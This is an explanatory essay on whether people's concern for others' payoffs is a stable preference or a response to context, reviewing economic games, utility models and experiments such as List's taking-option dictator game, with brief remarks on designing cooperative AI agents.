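# Is people's concern for others' payoffs a stable preference or a response to context, and what follows for building cooperative AI agents?

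## The games, and what it would mean for concern to be stable

Many people will give up money so that a stranger gets more, or so that someone who behaved unfairly gets less. Economists and psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with short games that pay real money, and they still disagree about whether it reflects a stable preference or a response to context. The same person may give half of a windfall to a stranger and then bargain as hard as possible with a car seller. That person might have one stable attitude to other people's money, which leads to different choices because the situations differ. Or they might have no stable attitude, and instead respond to windfalls with one set of habits and cues and to car purchases with another.

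A payoff is the money or points a player receives. Economists describe how much the player values each outcome with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the player chooses the one with the highest number. For a purely selfish person, the number depends only on their own payoff. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of the experiments, say a person has a social preference if the number also depends on at least one other person's payoff. That payoff can count positively or negatively, so someone who would pay to make a rival poorer has a social preference, as does someone who would pay to make a friend richer. Context means any feature of a situation other than the payoffs of the outcome chosen, including the other options, the wording, the partner, the source of the money, and the norms in force.

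People are often generous because they expect something back or because others are watching. To remove these motives, experimenters usually have the players meet only once, keep them anonymous and pay them what they earn. According to de Boer's *Social Preferences and Context Sensitivity* (2017), the economist Vernon Smith argued that a single encounter with no past or future is so unlike ordinary life that people may still protect their reputations out of habit. The usual reply is that most people play quite differently when the same game repeats, so they evidently understand how a single round differs. Smith answered that this shows only that reputation matters more in repeated play, not that it is absent from a single round. De Boer objects that this answer leaves hardly any result that could count against the reputation explanation, which seems a fair criticism.

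### The four games

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money, and the dictator decides how much of it to pass to a recipient, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator passes nothing. Dictators in experiments give about 20% on average, according to Fehr and Charness, but few give close to that amount. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, point out that gifts cluster at nothing and at exactly half. Students give less than other people. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences*, cite a representative American sample that gave 39% and a group of Caltech undergraduates who gave 14%.

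Grech and colleagues re-examined the experiments pooled in Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) and found that how much people gave also appeared to depend on the procedure. In some experiments, half the subjects were dictators and half were recipients. In others, everybody gave and received at the same time, or everybody decided but the experimenter carried out only half of the decisions. Any single figure for "dictator giving" therefore needs some care.

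In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, they split the sum as proposed; if not, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder accepts any positive amount, and a purely selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers.

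The offer is hard to interpret, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection also offers a good share. Some generosity does seem to be involved, and Capraro and colleagues cite studies in which proposers offered more than they believed they needed to. A rejection is clearer evidence, because it costs the responder money and, since the two never meet again, brings no later benefit. The 16% figure also understates how much people object to low offers, since most proposers avoid making them. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares two groups of responders. Nobody in either group accepts an offer of zero, and almost half of the Kenyan farmers in one group turn down 30%.

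Yet a small change in the rules removes much of this resistance. If several responders compete, and any one who accepts can get the deal, proposers offer far less and responders reject lopsided offers much less often. When proposers compete instead, the responder gets almost everything. Such competition is the closest laboratory equivalent to the car lot. Fehr and Charness call it a fundamental puzzle for the field that the same individuals behave very selfishly at one time and very generously at another.

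The prisoner's dilemma puts both players in the same position. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

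If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. So a purely selfish player defects whatever they expect the other to do, and two such players earn 1 each when they could have had 3. A situation where each player gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. Put more simply, cooperating in this table always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other does.

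Payoffs and utility need separate names because a game can be a prisoner's dilemma in its payoffs without being one in a player's utility. For example, a player might value each point the other receives at half a point of their own. By cooperating, this player gives up 1 point and gives the other 3, which they value at 1.5, so they cooperate whatever they expect the other to do.

In *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), Gächter, Lee and colleagues had 62 students play 15 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and didn't tell them any results until the end. Between 37% and 77% of the students cooperated, depending on the game. Only 11% cooperated every time and 8% defected every time. The other 81% cooperated in some games and defected in others.

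People with a stable concern for others can still switch between cooperating and defecting when helping costs them more or less money. In the game with the most cooperation, two cooperators earned £10.80 each and two defectors 20p each, while a lone defector got £12 and a lone cooperator nothing. In one of the games with the least cooperation, two cooperators earned £5 each, two defectors £4.80 each, a lone defector £9.80 and a lone cooperator nothing. A player who values another's pound at 50p cooperates in the first game and defects in the second, whatever they expect the other player to do. Switching would count against stable concern if it happened while the relevant payoffs stayed the same.

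The public goods game extends the social dilemma to a group. Each of $n$ players starts with an endowment $e$ and puts some amount $c_i$ of it, between nothing and everything, into a common pot. Every player then receives a fraction $m$ of the whole pot, whether or not they paid in. Player $i$'s payoff is

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + m\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j, \qquad \frac{1}{n} < m < 1.$$

A player who contributes a token gets back less than a token because $m$ is below 1, but the group gets back more than a token in total because $m$ is above $1/n$. With four players, 20 tokens each and $m = 0.4$, everyone earns 32 if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. A purely selfish player therefore contributes nothing. Many people contribute anyway when they play once,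 although Fehr and Charness note that when a group plays a known number of rounds, cooperation is often extremely low in the last one.

### Five kinds of stability

Researchers who call social preferences "stable" or "unstable" may have quite different comparisons in mind. At least five are in use.

| Stability across | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The date | The game, the options, the wording and the kind of partner |
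| Tasks | The game, say from ultimatum to public goods | The person |
| Sets of options | The alternatives on offer, say a new option to take the other player's money | The payoffs of the original options |
| Descriptions | The words for the game or for its moves | Every option and every payoff |
| Partners | Who is on the other side: a friend, a stranger, a machine | The options, the payoffs and the wording |

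These kinds of stability are not equally hard to test. Stability over time is fairly simple to test in principle. Fehr and Charness recommend using the same instrument on both dates and collecting many choices at different prices, because noise in a single choice will look like a change in preference.

The sharpest tests change the set of options or the description of the game. If a person's preferences are outcome-based, meaning that they depend only on who gets what, then adding another option or renaming the game cannot change how that person ranks "five dollars each" against "ten for me and none for you." If the ranking does flip, reliably and in many people, their preferences are not outcome-based, however generous or selfish they are on average.

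Differences between games are harder to interpret. Somebody who gives in the dictator game and defects in the prisoner's dilemma may care about others equally in both, but not want to be the only one who cooperates. Beliefs about what the other player will do matter in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game. A person's choices can therefore differ between games because their preference shifts or because their expectations differ while their preference stays constant, and we often can't tell which from the choices alone.

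Whether a theory allows concern to vary between partners depends on how strict it is. Capraro and colleagues let an outcome-based preference depend on who is involved as well as on the money, so it can account for a person who cares about a sister but not about a stranger. That person does contradict the stricter idea of a fixed term in the utility function that gives others' payoffs the same weight in every situation.

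People's concern for others' payoffs can be stable over time without being stable across tasks, as the Orma of Kenya illustrate. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran anonymous one-shot games among them, de Boer reports, people who owned cattle contributed a lot in the public goods game but were not especially generous in the ultimatum game. Wage labourers and tradesmen did the reverse. The Orma connected the public goods game with the *Harambee*, a collection for local projects such as a school, to which people are supposed to give in proportion to their wealth. A cattle owner who repeated the same two choices every year would be completely stable over time, yet a researcher who had seen only the ultimatum game would badly misjudge how much that person would give for a school.

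Someone who builds AI agents can make the same misjudgement. An agent that divides work or money with people has to predict what they will do, and if it has learned a person's generosity from one kind of choice, it will predict badly wherever that generosity does not carry over. The designer must also decide whether the agent's own concern for others should be a fixed term or respond to the situation. Small errors in that concern can lead to bad outcomes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the whole is only as good as the weaker part. Both value the quality of the whole, plus a bonus for having chosen the lower number. Their interests lie close to the public's, yet the only pair of choices from which neither can gain by changing its own choice is zero and zero. With language models, the designer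 may not know what the agent values. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found that preferences estimated from elicitation tasks, which are simple choices meant to measure a preference directly, did not consistently predict how the models played in social dilemmas.

One view is that concern for others' payoffs is a fixed part of a person's preferences, with weights that differ between people but not between situations. Fehr and Charness show that such preferences can explain even why responders who strongly dislike unequal splits accept a tiny share when they have to compete for it. Capraro and colleagues reply that no function of the payoffs alone fits all the experiments, because people also react to the other options and to the words that describe them. A third possibility is that motives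 are stable but lead to different behavior in different contexts. In an example from Fehr and Charness, a responder who resents unkindness rejects a low offer if the proposer chose it but accepts the same offer if it was drawn at random.

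## The view that concern for others is a fixed part of what a person wants

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) argued that "a single simple model" can explain the mixture of fair and selfish behaviour in experiments, as long as some people care about fairness and others don't. On their account, people's preferences stay the same when they move from bargaining to a market, but they have less power in a market to prevent an unfair outcome.

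A fixed term is attractive partly because it limits how freely a theorist can adjust the theory to fit the results. An economist who can choose a new weight for every experiment can explain any result after the fact but can't predict the next one. If each person has just one or two fixed weights, the economist can estimate them in one game and use them to predict what that person will do in a game nobody has run yet.

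Fixed weights also allow welfare analysis, which means judging whether a change makes people better off by their own standards. Suppose someone values a neighbour's dollar half as much as their own. A tax that takes 10 dollars from them and gives the neighbour 30 makes them better off by the equivalent of 5 dollars. If the weight were a half under one description of the tax and zero under another, whether the tax was good for them would depend on which description was used.

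### A fixed weight on other people's money

The simplest formula, which Capraro and colleagues trace to the economist John Ledyard, adds up everyone else's payoffs and multiplies the sum by one number:

$$U_i = \pi_i + w_i \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_j$$

Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s utility, $\pi_i$ is that player's own payoff, $\pi_j$ is another player $j$'s payoff, and $w_i$ is player $i$'s altruism weight. The weight is zero for a selfish player and negative for a spiteful one.

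In the prisoner's dilemma in the table above, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3, so for a player with altruism weight $w$, cooperation is at least as good as defection whenever $3w \geq 1$. The player therefore cooperates if $w$ is above 1/3 and defects if it is below, whatever they expect the other player to do.

The formula has difficulty explaining behavior in the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects 20 dollars out of 100 must have $20 + 80w < 0$, which means a weight below −1/4, and nobody with a negative weight gives anything away in a dictator game. A mix of altruists who give and spiteful people who reject doesn't fit the results well either. Capraro and colleagues report a calculation by the economist David Levine that, given the amount of spite implied by the rejection rate, proposers should offer substantially more than they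 do. The formula also predicts that a dictator will give everything or nothing, because each dollar passed on costs 1 and is worth $w$ to the giver, yet a gift of exactly half is one of the two most common choices.

### Dislike of unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt's solution was to let the sign of the concern depend on who is ahead. In their formula, which engineers later borrowed as a reward for learning agents, a person dislikes payoff gaps in both directions:

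$$U_i = \pi_i - \frac{A_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(\pi_j - \pi_i, 0) - \frac{B_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(\pi_i - \pi_j, 0)$$

There are $n$ players. The first sum adds up how far player $i$ is behind each of the others, and $A_i$ is the weight on being behind. The second sum adds up how far player $i$ is ahead, with weight $B_i$. Dividing by $n-1$ stops these terms from growing just because the group is larger. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $B$ is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than $A$. Someone with $B = 1$ would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible. They set no upper limit on $A$, because they believed that some people have values as high as $A = 4$. Such a person would pay a dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

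In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to cooperate gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and $4 - 4B$ from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when $B$ is at least 1/4. This threshold matches the altruism weight of 1/3, because a player who is ahead and has $B = 1/4$ puts a weight of 3/4 on their own payoff and 1/4 on the other's, so the other's point counts a third as much as their own. A player who expects the other to defect gets $-4A$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so no value of $A$ makes cooperation worthwhile.

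Two players with $B$ above 1/4 therefore face a coordination problem instead of a dilemma, because each wants to do what the other does. If both weights are 1/2, a player cooperates only when they think the other is at least 75% likely to cooperate. This gives defenders of fixed preferences a good explanation for a finding that seems to count against their view. People cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when the experimenter calls it the "community game" rather than the "Wall Street game". Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the friendlier name changes what players expect of each other without changing their preferences.

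In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer offers a share $s$ below one half. The responder gets $s$ and falls behind by $1 - 2s$, so accepting is worth $s - A(1 - 2s)$ and rejecting is worth nothing. The responder rejects any share below

$$\frac{A}{1 + 2A}.$$

The threshold is 20% of the money when $A = 1/3$ and 30% when $A = 3/4$, and it approaches but never reaches one half as $A$ grows. A proposer with $B$ above 1/2 offers an equal split because they dislike being ahead. Any other proposer offers only as much as they think the responder requires.

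The dictator game has no such threat. Passing on a dollar costs the dictator 1 and shrinks the lead by 2, which is worth $2B$, so a dictator gives only if $B$ exceeds 1/2, and then gives until the split is equal. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute this. In one experiment, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest letting the discomfort of being ahead rise faster as the lead widens, so that a dictator stops giving once the lead is tolerable. That seems reasonable, but it adds a parameter.

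The best argument for the model is how well one set of weights predicts behavior across different games. Fehr and Schmidt chose weights to match behavior in ultimatum bargaining. They set $A$ to 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%, and set $B$ above 1/2 for 40% of people. They then applied the same weights to other games.

Suppose two responders compete for an offer of 3 dollars out of 100, and one expects the other to accept. If this responder rejects the offer, they get nothing and end up 97 dollars behind the proposer and 3 behind the rival. Their utility is $-50A$, where $A$ is the weight they put on being behind. If they accept and win the draw, their utility is $3 - 47A - 1.5B$, where $B$ is the weight on being ahead. This is higher for every permitted $A$ and $B$. Even someone who strongly dislikes unequal splits therefore accepts, because refusing would not prevent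 one. With five responders, the assumed distribution of weights implies an 83% chance that at least one has $A = 0$ and would accept any offer. In an experiment with five competing responders, 71% were willing to accept zero by the last round.

The model predicts that a player in a public goods game contributes only if the return on a token plus $B$ is at least 1. When each token returns half a token to every member of a group of four, one player who won't contribute is enough to deter the rest, and under the assumed weights fewer than 3% of groups have no such player. The model therefore predicts almost no contributions. Across the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of people contributed nothing in the final round, so the model doesn't explain why about a quarter of people still contributed.

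The prediction changes when players can pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing who contributed. A free rider earns more than the contributors, and a contributor with a large $A$ will pay to close the gap. In a group of four, a single contributor with $A = 1.5$ and a large enough $B$ will punish if taking away a point costs less than 0.2 points. Selfish players can foresee this and contribute. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61% of groups could sustain full contributions in this way, and about 80% of the players in the experiment contributed everything. They rightly call this a rough test, but it would have been hard to do better without changing the weights between games.

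Bolton and Ockenfels proposed a similar theory around the same time, in which people compare their own share of the total with an equal share rather than comparing themselves with each of the other players.

### Concern for the total and for the worst-off

A model may fit people's choices across these games and still be wrong about why they make them. Charness and Rabin point out in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* that a responder in the ultimatum game can hurt the proposer only by making payoffs more equal, and has reason to do so only after a stingy offer. Rejection could therefore come from dislike of inequality or from anger. They designed 29 games to separate such motives and ran them with 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley.

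In a version of the ultimatum game without a proposer, a player chooses either 200 for themselves and 800 for the other person, or nothing for both. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that everyone with $A$ above 1/3 will choose nothing for both, and their assumed weights put 70% of people in that group. None of the 36 players did. When the other person had first turned down an equal split, about one in ten did. Being behind does not seem to be what bothers most people about a low offer.

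Charness and Rabin's own formula lets the weight on the other person's payoff depend on who is ahead, without fixing its sign in advance:

$$U_i = \begin{cases}(1-\rho)\,\pi_i + \rho\,\pi_j & \text{if } \pi_i \geq \pi_j\\ (1-\sigma)\,\pi_i + \sigma\,\pi_j & \text{if } \pi_i < \pi_j\end{cases}$$

The weight on the other's payoff is $\rho$ when player $i$ is ahead and $\sigma$ when player $i$ is behind. To capture reciprocity, both weights fall by $\theta$ if the other player has misbehaved. Without $\theta$, the older theories correspond to ranges of $\rho$ and $\sigma$. A competitive person puts no positive weight on the other's payoff in either position. A person with what Charness and Rabin call difference aversion, which includes Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, helps those behind and harms those ahead. A person with social-welfare preferences values everybody's payoff, and values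 the other person's more when that person is poorer.

They counted how many of the 232 choices in their two-person dictator games were consistent with each kind of preference. They also looked separately at the choices where a theory allows only one of the two options, since no choice can contradict a theory that allows both.

| Preference | Weights | Choices consistent with it | Choices consistent where it allows one option |
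|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | $\rho = \sigma = 0$ | 68% | 64% |
| Competitive | $\sigma \leq \rho \leq 0$ | 60% | 53% |
| Difference aversion | $\sigma < 0 < \rho < 1$ | 75% | 46% |
| Social welfare | $0 < \sigma \leq \rho \leq 1$ | 97% | 87% |

Social-welfare preferences do best on both counts, although the 97% flatters them. They allowed only one option in 62 of the 232 choices.

In the most telling choice, players could take 400 each, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player. About half took the second option, so they gave up 25 and put themselves behind. Nobody who dislikes being behind would do this, and it requires a $\sigma$ of at least 1/15. But when choosing equality didn't reduce their own payoff, 31% chose 400 each over 400 for themselves and 750 for the other player, so some people do dislike being behind.

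Charness and Rabin also estimated one pair of weights for everyone in the role of the deciding player. They found $\rho$ to be about 0.42 and $\sigma$ almost exactly zero, which means the average player cares a good deal about people who have less and hardly at all about people who have more. With these weights, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma again depends on expectations, and a player should cooperate if they think the other is at least 60% likely to. Two theories that assume different motives can therefore predict very similar behaviour.

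Charness and Rabin acknowledge that their estimates depend on which games they chose, and that their simple alternative model, which leaves out reciprocity, cannot explain why anyone rejects an ultimatum offer. They also accept that their data arguably allow for a minority of people who dislike inequality, and Fehr and Schmidt's model requires only a minority.

Later estimates give Fehr and Schmidt's model more support. Fehr and Charness describe a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi of 297 estimates from 41 articles. The average weight on another's payoff was −0.53 when a person had less than the other and 0.33 when they had more, which is consistent with inequity aversion. But the weight when behind was −0.27 in dictator experiments and −0.73 in games of strategy. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, these figures imply rejecting offers below about 17% and 30% of the money, respectively. A fixed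 weight should not vary that much between types of game. Some of the difference may be due to the experiments having different participants, but reciprocity is also a likely cause.

### Testing whether any utility function fits

All of these models assume that a person's choices come from some utility function over payoffs. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested that assumption directly. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger, under 8 budgets in most sessions and 11 in the last. In a typical decision, a student divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed. A point was worth 10 cents. Depending on the budget, students gave up between a quarter of a point and 4 points for each point the other person received. The experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random.

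The test comes from the theory of revealed preference. If someone chooses one division when they could have had another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much as the second, and strictly more if the second would have left part of the budget unspent. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that these revealed preferences not contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of choices.

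Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to the student if kept or 1 point to a stranger if passed. The student keeps 5, which gives the student 15 points and the stranger 35. With another 40 tokens, each now worth 1 point if kept or 3 if passed, the student keeps 35 and gets 35 points to the stranger's 15. In each case, the student could have produced the other division with tokens left over. The student passes more tokens when passing one gives up more points and gives the stranger fewer. No utility function that values both payoffs could produce these two choices.

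Of the 176 students, 18 broke a consistency rule at least once. A tiny change in one choice would have removed the problem for most of them, and only 3 students, or 1.7%, broke the rules seriously. The test was reasonably hard to pass. Andreoni and Miller simulated people who divide their tokens at random and found that 78% broke the rules with 8 budgets and 95% with 11. They concluded that "altruism is rational", meaning that people can be as consistent in giving money away as in buying groceries.

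The students were consistent in quite different ways. About 23% kept everything every time. Another 14% always equalised the two payoffs, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these types, which made 47% selfish, 30% egalitarian and 22% utilitarian. To describe the less exact students, they used a utility function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

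$$U_s = \left[a\,\pi_s^{\,k} + (1-a)\,\pi_o^{\,k}\right]^{1/k}$$

The student's own payoff is $\pi_s$, with weight $a$, and the other person's is $\pi_o$. The parameter $k$, which cannot exceed 1, sets how readily the student trades equality for a larger total. When $k = 1$, the formula is a weighted sum. As $k$ falls, the student dislikes inequality more, and in the limit cares only about the smaller payoff. The last two columns of the table follow from Andreoni and Miller's estimates.

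| Group | $a$ | $k$ | Tokens kept when giving a point costs 1 | Tokens kept when it costs 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 0.76 | 0.62 | 95% | 68% |
| Nearly egalitarian | 0.65 | −0.35 | 62% | 70% |
| Nearly utilitarian | 0.58 | 0.67 | 72% | 13% |

The nearly selfish students would look entirely selfish in ordinary dictator games alone, yet they give away a third of their tokens when giving is cheap. The nearly egalitarian students keep more when giving is cheap, because they then need fewer tokens to equalize payoffs. Even the students who never gave anything may not be perfectly selfish, since, as Fehr and Charness note, nobody offered them a price of giving below a quarter.

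Andreoni and Miller also used the fitted functions to predict the results of other experiments. In one of their earlier studies, people playing 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners cooperated 20% of the time, and the functions predicted between 6% and 22%. The predictions for public goods games were close to contributions in the first round but too high for the last.

In the final session, the experimenters instead fixed the division of tokens and let each of 34 students set the value of a token, from nothing to 10 cents. With 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the stranger, the full value gave the student 1 dollar and the stranger 13. A lower value shrank the gap by making both poorer. Eight of the 34 lowered the value in at least one of these choices. Andreoni and Miller's own formula does not allow for this, because in it no one would ever pay to make another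 person poorer. Fehr and Schmidt's formula fits even less well. It predicts that anyone with $A$ above 1/12 would set the value to zero in this example, but only one student ever set a value of zero.

### Students and everyone else

Most of this evidence comes from students, who turn out to be a poor guide to other people. Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits, with various co-authors, gave each person in several populations 50 randomly drawn budgets and estimated the same kind of utility function for each. Fehr and Charness collect the results. "Near equal weight" means a weight on one's own payoff between 0.45 and 0.55, and "close to selfish" means one above 0.95. The last column counts people with $k$ below zero, who care more about equality than about the total.

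| Population | People | Near equal weight | Close to selfish | Favour equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley students | 148 | 8% | 40% | 37% |
| Yale law students | 208 | 15% | 32% | 20% |
| US medical students | 503 | 26% | 28% | 29% |
| US physicians | 208 | 37% | 15% | 48% |
| US adults under 40 | 309 | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| US adults over 40 | 693 | 28% | 16% | 57% |

Age does not explain the gap, since the adults under 40 are far less selfish than the students. Income and education apparently do not explain it either, because adults with high incomes and education looked much like other adults.

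The budgets in these studies never let anyone pay to make another person poorer, so they cannot detect inequality aversion. The economist Rudolf Kerschbamer devised a test that can, in which people repeatedly choose between an equal split and various unequal ones. According to Fehr and Charness, studies using it classify 7 to 12% of students as inequality averse, compared with 23 to 68% of people in broad population samples. They classify 29 to 58% of students as selfish, but only 5 to 20% of people in the broader samples. Charness and Rabin's doubts about inequality aversion, like other criticisms of Fehr and Schmidt that rely on student data, may therefore hold mainly for the sort of people tested.

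Differences between people don't count against fixed preferences, since the theory allows people to differ in the weight they put on others' payoffs. Fehr and Charness use these differences to support the theory, because a few selfish players can make fair-minded ones act selfishly, and a few fair-minded players can make selfish ones act fairly.

### Consistency within one frame

Andreoni and Miller's test is the strongest evidence that concern for others behaves like an ordinary preference. But each student made all the choices in one sitting, with one set of instructions and one kind of partner. Passing the test shows that some utility function fits those choices, but not that the same function would fit choices made a year later or under different instructions.

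A student might equalise payoffs whenever the instructions are worded in terms of sharing, and keep everything whenever they are worded in terms of earnings. This student would pass the consistency test perfectly under either wording, and the contradiction would appear only if the experimenter ran both versions and compared the choices. High consistency within each frame is therefore what one would expect both from people with fixed preferences and from people who adopt a new but orderly preference for each situation.

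Andreoni and Miller recognized this and sketched a more general utility function that depends on the two payoffs and on features of the game, such as its rules, the players' anonymity, the other player's sex and the framing of the decision. They suggest that preferences may be well behaved for any given set of features and may shift systematically when those features change. They left that for later work, but one of their footnotes gives some indication of how large the shifts could be. When giving a dollar cost a dollar, their students gave away 23% of the money. Dictators gave 9% and 15% in two prominent studies that Andreoni and Miller left out when comparing their predictions with other dictator games. Those studies used a "double blind" procedure, designed so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what.

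## The view that concern depends on the options and the words

Andreoni and Miller left open how much preferences shift with the features of a game. The most direct tests add an option or change the wording while keeping the payoffs of the original options the same. People change their choices in most of these experiments, though not every result has held up.

### Letting the dictator take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let dictators take money as well as give it. The subjects were undergraduates at the University of Maryland, in two rooms with no contact between them. Everybody got $5, and each dictator got another $5. In the baseline, a dictator could pass anything from nothing to $5 to a partner in the other room, in steps of 50 cents. A second group could do the same or take $1 from the partner. A third group could take up to $5. A fourth group had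 the same options as the third, but dictators and partners first earned their money by sorting and handling letters for a charity fundraiser for 30 minutes. Dictators earned $10 and their partners $5.

| Treatment | Dictators | Gave | Left the money alone | Took | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | 29% | not possible | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | about 45% | about 20% | $0.33 |
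| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | under 40% | over half | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | 66% | 28% | −$1.00 |

The baseline results resembled those of other dictator games. Adding one option to take money from the recipient halved the share of dictators who gave, though only about a fifth used that option. When dictators could take as much as they could give, almost nobody gave, and the median dictator took $4.50. When participants had worked for the money, there was much less taking, but giving did not recover.

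The average gift among those who still gave was between 31% and 42% of the money available, compared with 38% in the baseline. So the wider menu had much less effect on the size of these gifts than on whether people gave at all.

Bardsley had run a similar experiment earlier, reported in *Dictator Game Giving* (2008). In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and the option to take reversed their generosity. Capraro and colleagues cite a third study, by Cappelen and co-authors, with a similar result.

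### What a function of payoffs cannot do

Suppose someone gives $2.50 in List's baseline. That leaves both players with $7.50, when the giver could have left the split at 10 and 5. If the giver's utility depends only on who gets what, and they are not indifferent between the two, then

$$U(7.50,\ 7.50) > U(10,\ 5).$$

Now the menu also includes taking $1, which leads to a split of $11 and $4. The old outcomes have the same payoffs as before, so a utility function based on payoffs still ranks $7.50 each highest among them. On the longer menu, a person with this function can only give $2.50 again or, if they like the new split best of all, take the dollar. They can't switch to giving nothing, because they passed over that option on the short menu and its payoffs haven't changed. No outcome-based utility function of any shape can describe someone who gives on the short menu but neither gives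 nor takes on the long one.

Adding a "warm glow", the pleasure of giving itself, does not help. As Capraro and colleagues point out, the utility function still depends only on monetary outcomes, since the size of a gift depends on how much money each person ends up with. Replacing utility maximisation with another decision rule, such as minimising the worst regret, does not help either. A dictator faces no uncertainty, so the option with the least regret is the one with the highest utility.

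Each of List's subjects saw only one menu, so we can't observe anyone switching. But if the groups were alike, the argument implies that an extra option can only draw people away from the old ones, so the share who leave the money alone can't rise. That share rose from 29% to about 45%. The share of givers fell by 36 percentage points while only about 20% took the dollar, so at least 16 people in 100 would have given under the original menu but did nothing when they could also take.

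Chance could easily produce that 16-point gap, because with 24 people in one group and 46 in the other, its standard error is about 12 points. List did show with reasonable confidence that fewer people gave. A determined defender of outcome-based preferences can still reply that people who would otherwise have given took instead, and that some people prefer either an equal split or a very selfish one to anything in between.

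This reply doesn't reconcile the formulas that economists use with the results, though. In Ledyard's, Fehr and Schmidt's, and Andreoni and Miller's formulas, a dictator's utility rises until the split reaches the dictator's preferred point and falls after it. Someone who most prefers to give $2.50 would still give $2.50 if taking money were also allowed, so adding that option should not reduce the share of givers. That share fell from 71% to 35% and then to 10%, and both drops are statistically significant.

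In Fehr and Schmidt's case the algebra is simple. If the dictator transfers $g$ dollars, with $g$ negative for taking, the dictator ends up with $10 - g$ and the partner with $5 + g$. As long as the dictator is ahead, utility is

$$10 - g - B(5 - 2g) = 10 - 5B - (1 - 2B)\,g.$$

When $B$ is above 1/2, utility rises with $g$ until the payoffs are equal, so the dictator gives $2.50 on every menu. When $B$ is below 1/2, utility falls with $g$, so the dictator chooses the lowest $g$ available, giving nothing in the baseline, taking $1 in the second treatment and taking $5 in the third. Once taking is possible, only a dictator whose $B$ is exactly 1/2 might leave the money alone. But about 45% did so when they could take a dollar, and 66% did after working for the money. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that discomfort might grow with the size of the lead. That would let some people stop at in-between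 splits, but each would still have one favourite split and give the same amount on every menu that contained it.

Comparing the two groups who could take up to $5 requires no assumption about shapes. They had the same options and the same final payoffs, and differed only in whether they had worked for the money. Working for it cut the share of dictators who took from over half to 28%. The dictators and their partners had already spent half an hour sorting letters, and nothing the dictators chose could change that. The effect is a little surprising, since the dictators had earned twice as much as their partners for the same task.

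The available options also mattered in an ultimatum experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, cited by Capraro and colleagues. Responders rejected the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Reciprocity can explain this, because an offer is kinder when the alternatives were worse for the responder. It explains List's results less easily, because the partner in a dictator game has done nothing to reciprocate.

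### What changes within a person

Comparisons between groups can't show which people change their giving when the menu changes. If List's groups were alike, at least 61 people in 100 would give on the first menu but not on the third. The other 39 may include some whose giving does not depend on the menu, possibly including the 10% who gave even when they could have taken all their partner's money. To find out, an experimenter has to observe the same person on different menus.

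Cui, Dai and Alevy (2025), in *The Measurement of Changes in Distributional Preferences*, studied 218 students in Changchun, China. Each student divided tokens 20 times under different prices of giving, as in Andreoni and Miller's experiments. The last ten budgets were nearly the same as the first ten, but in a different order. Before each of the last ten choices, one group saw the largest gift anyone in their session had made in the previous round. The other group didn't, so the experimenters could separate the effect of this information from changes that would have happened over the 20 rounds anyway.

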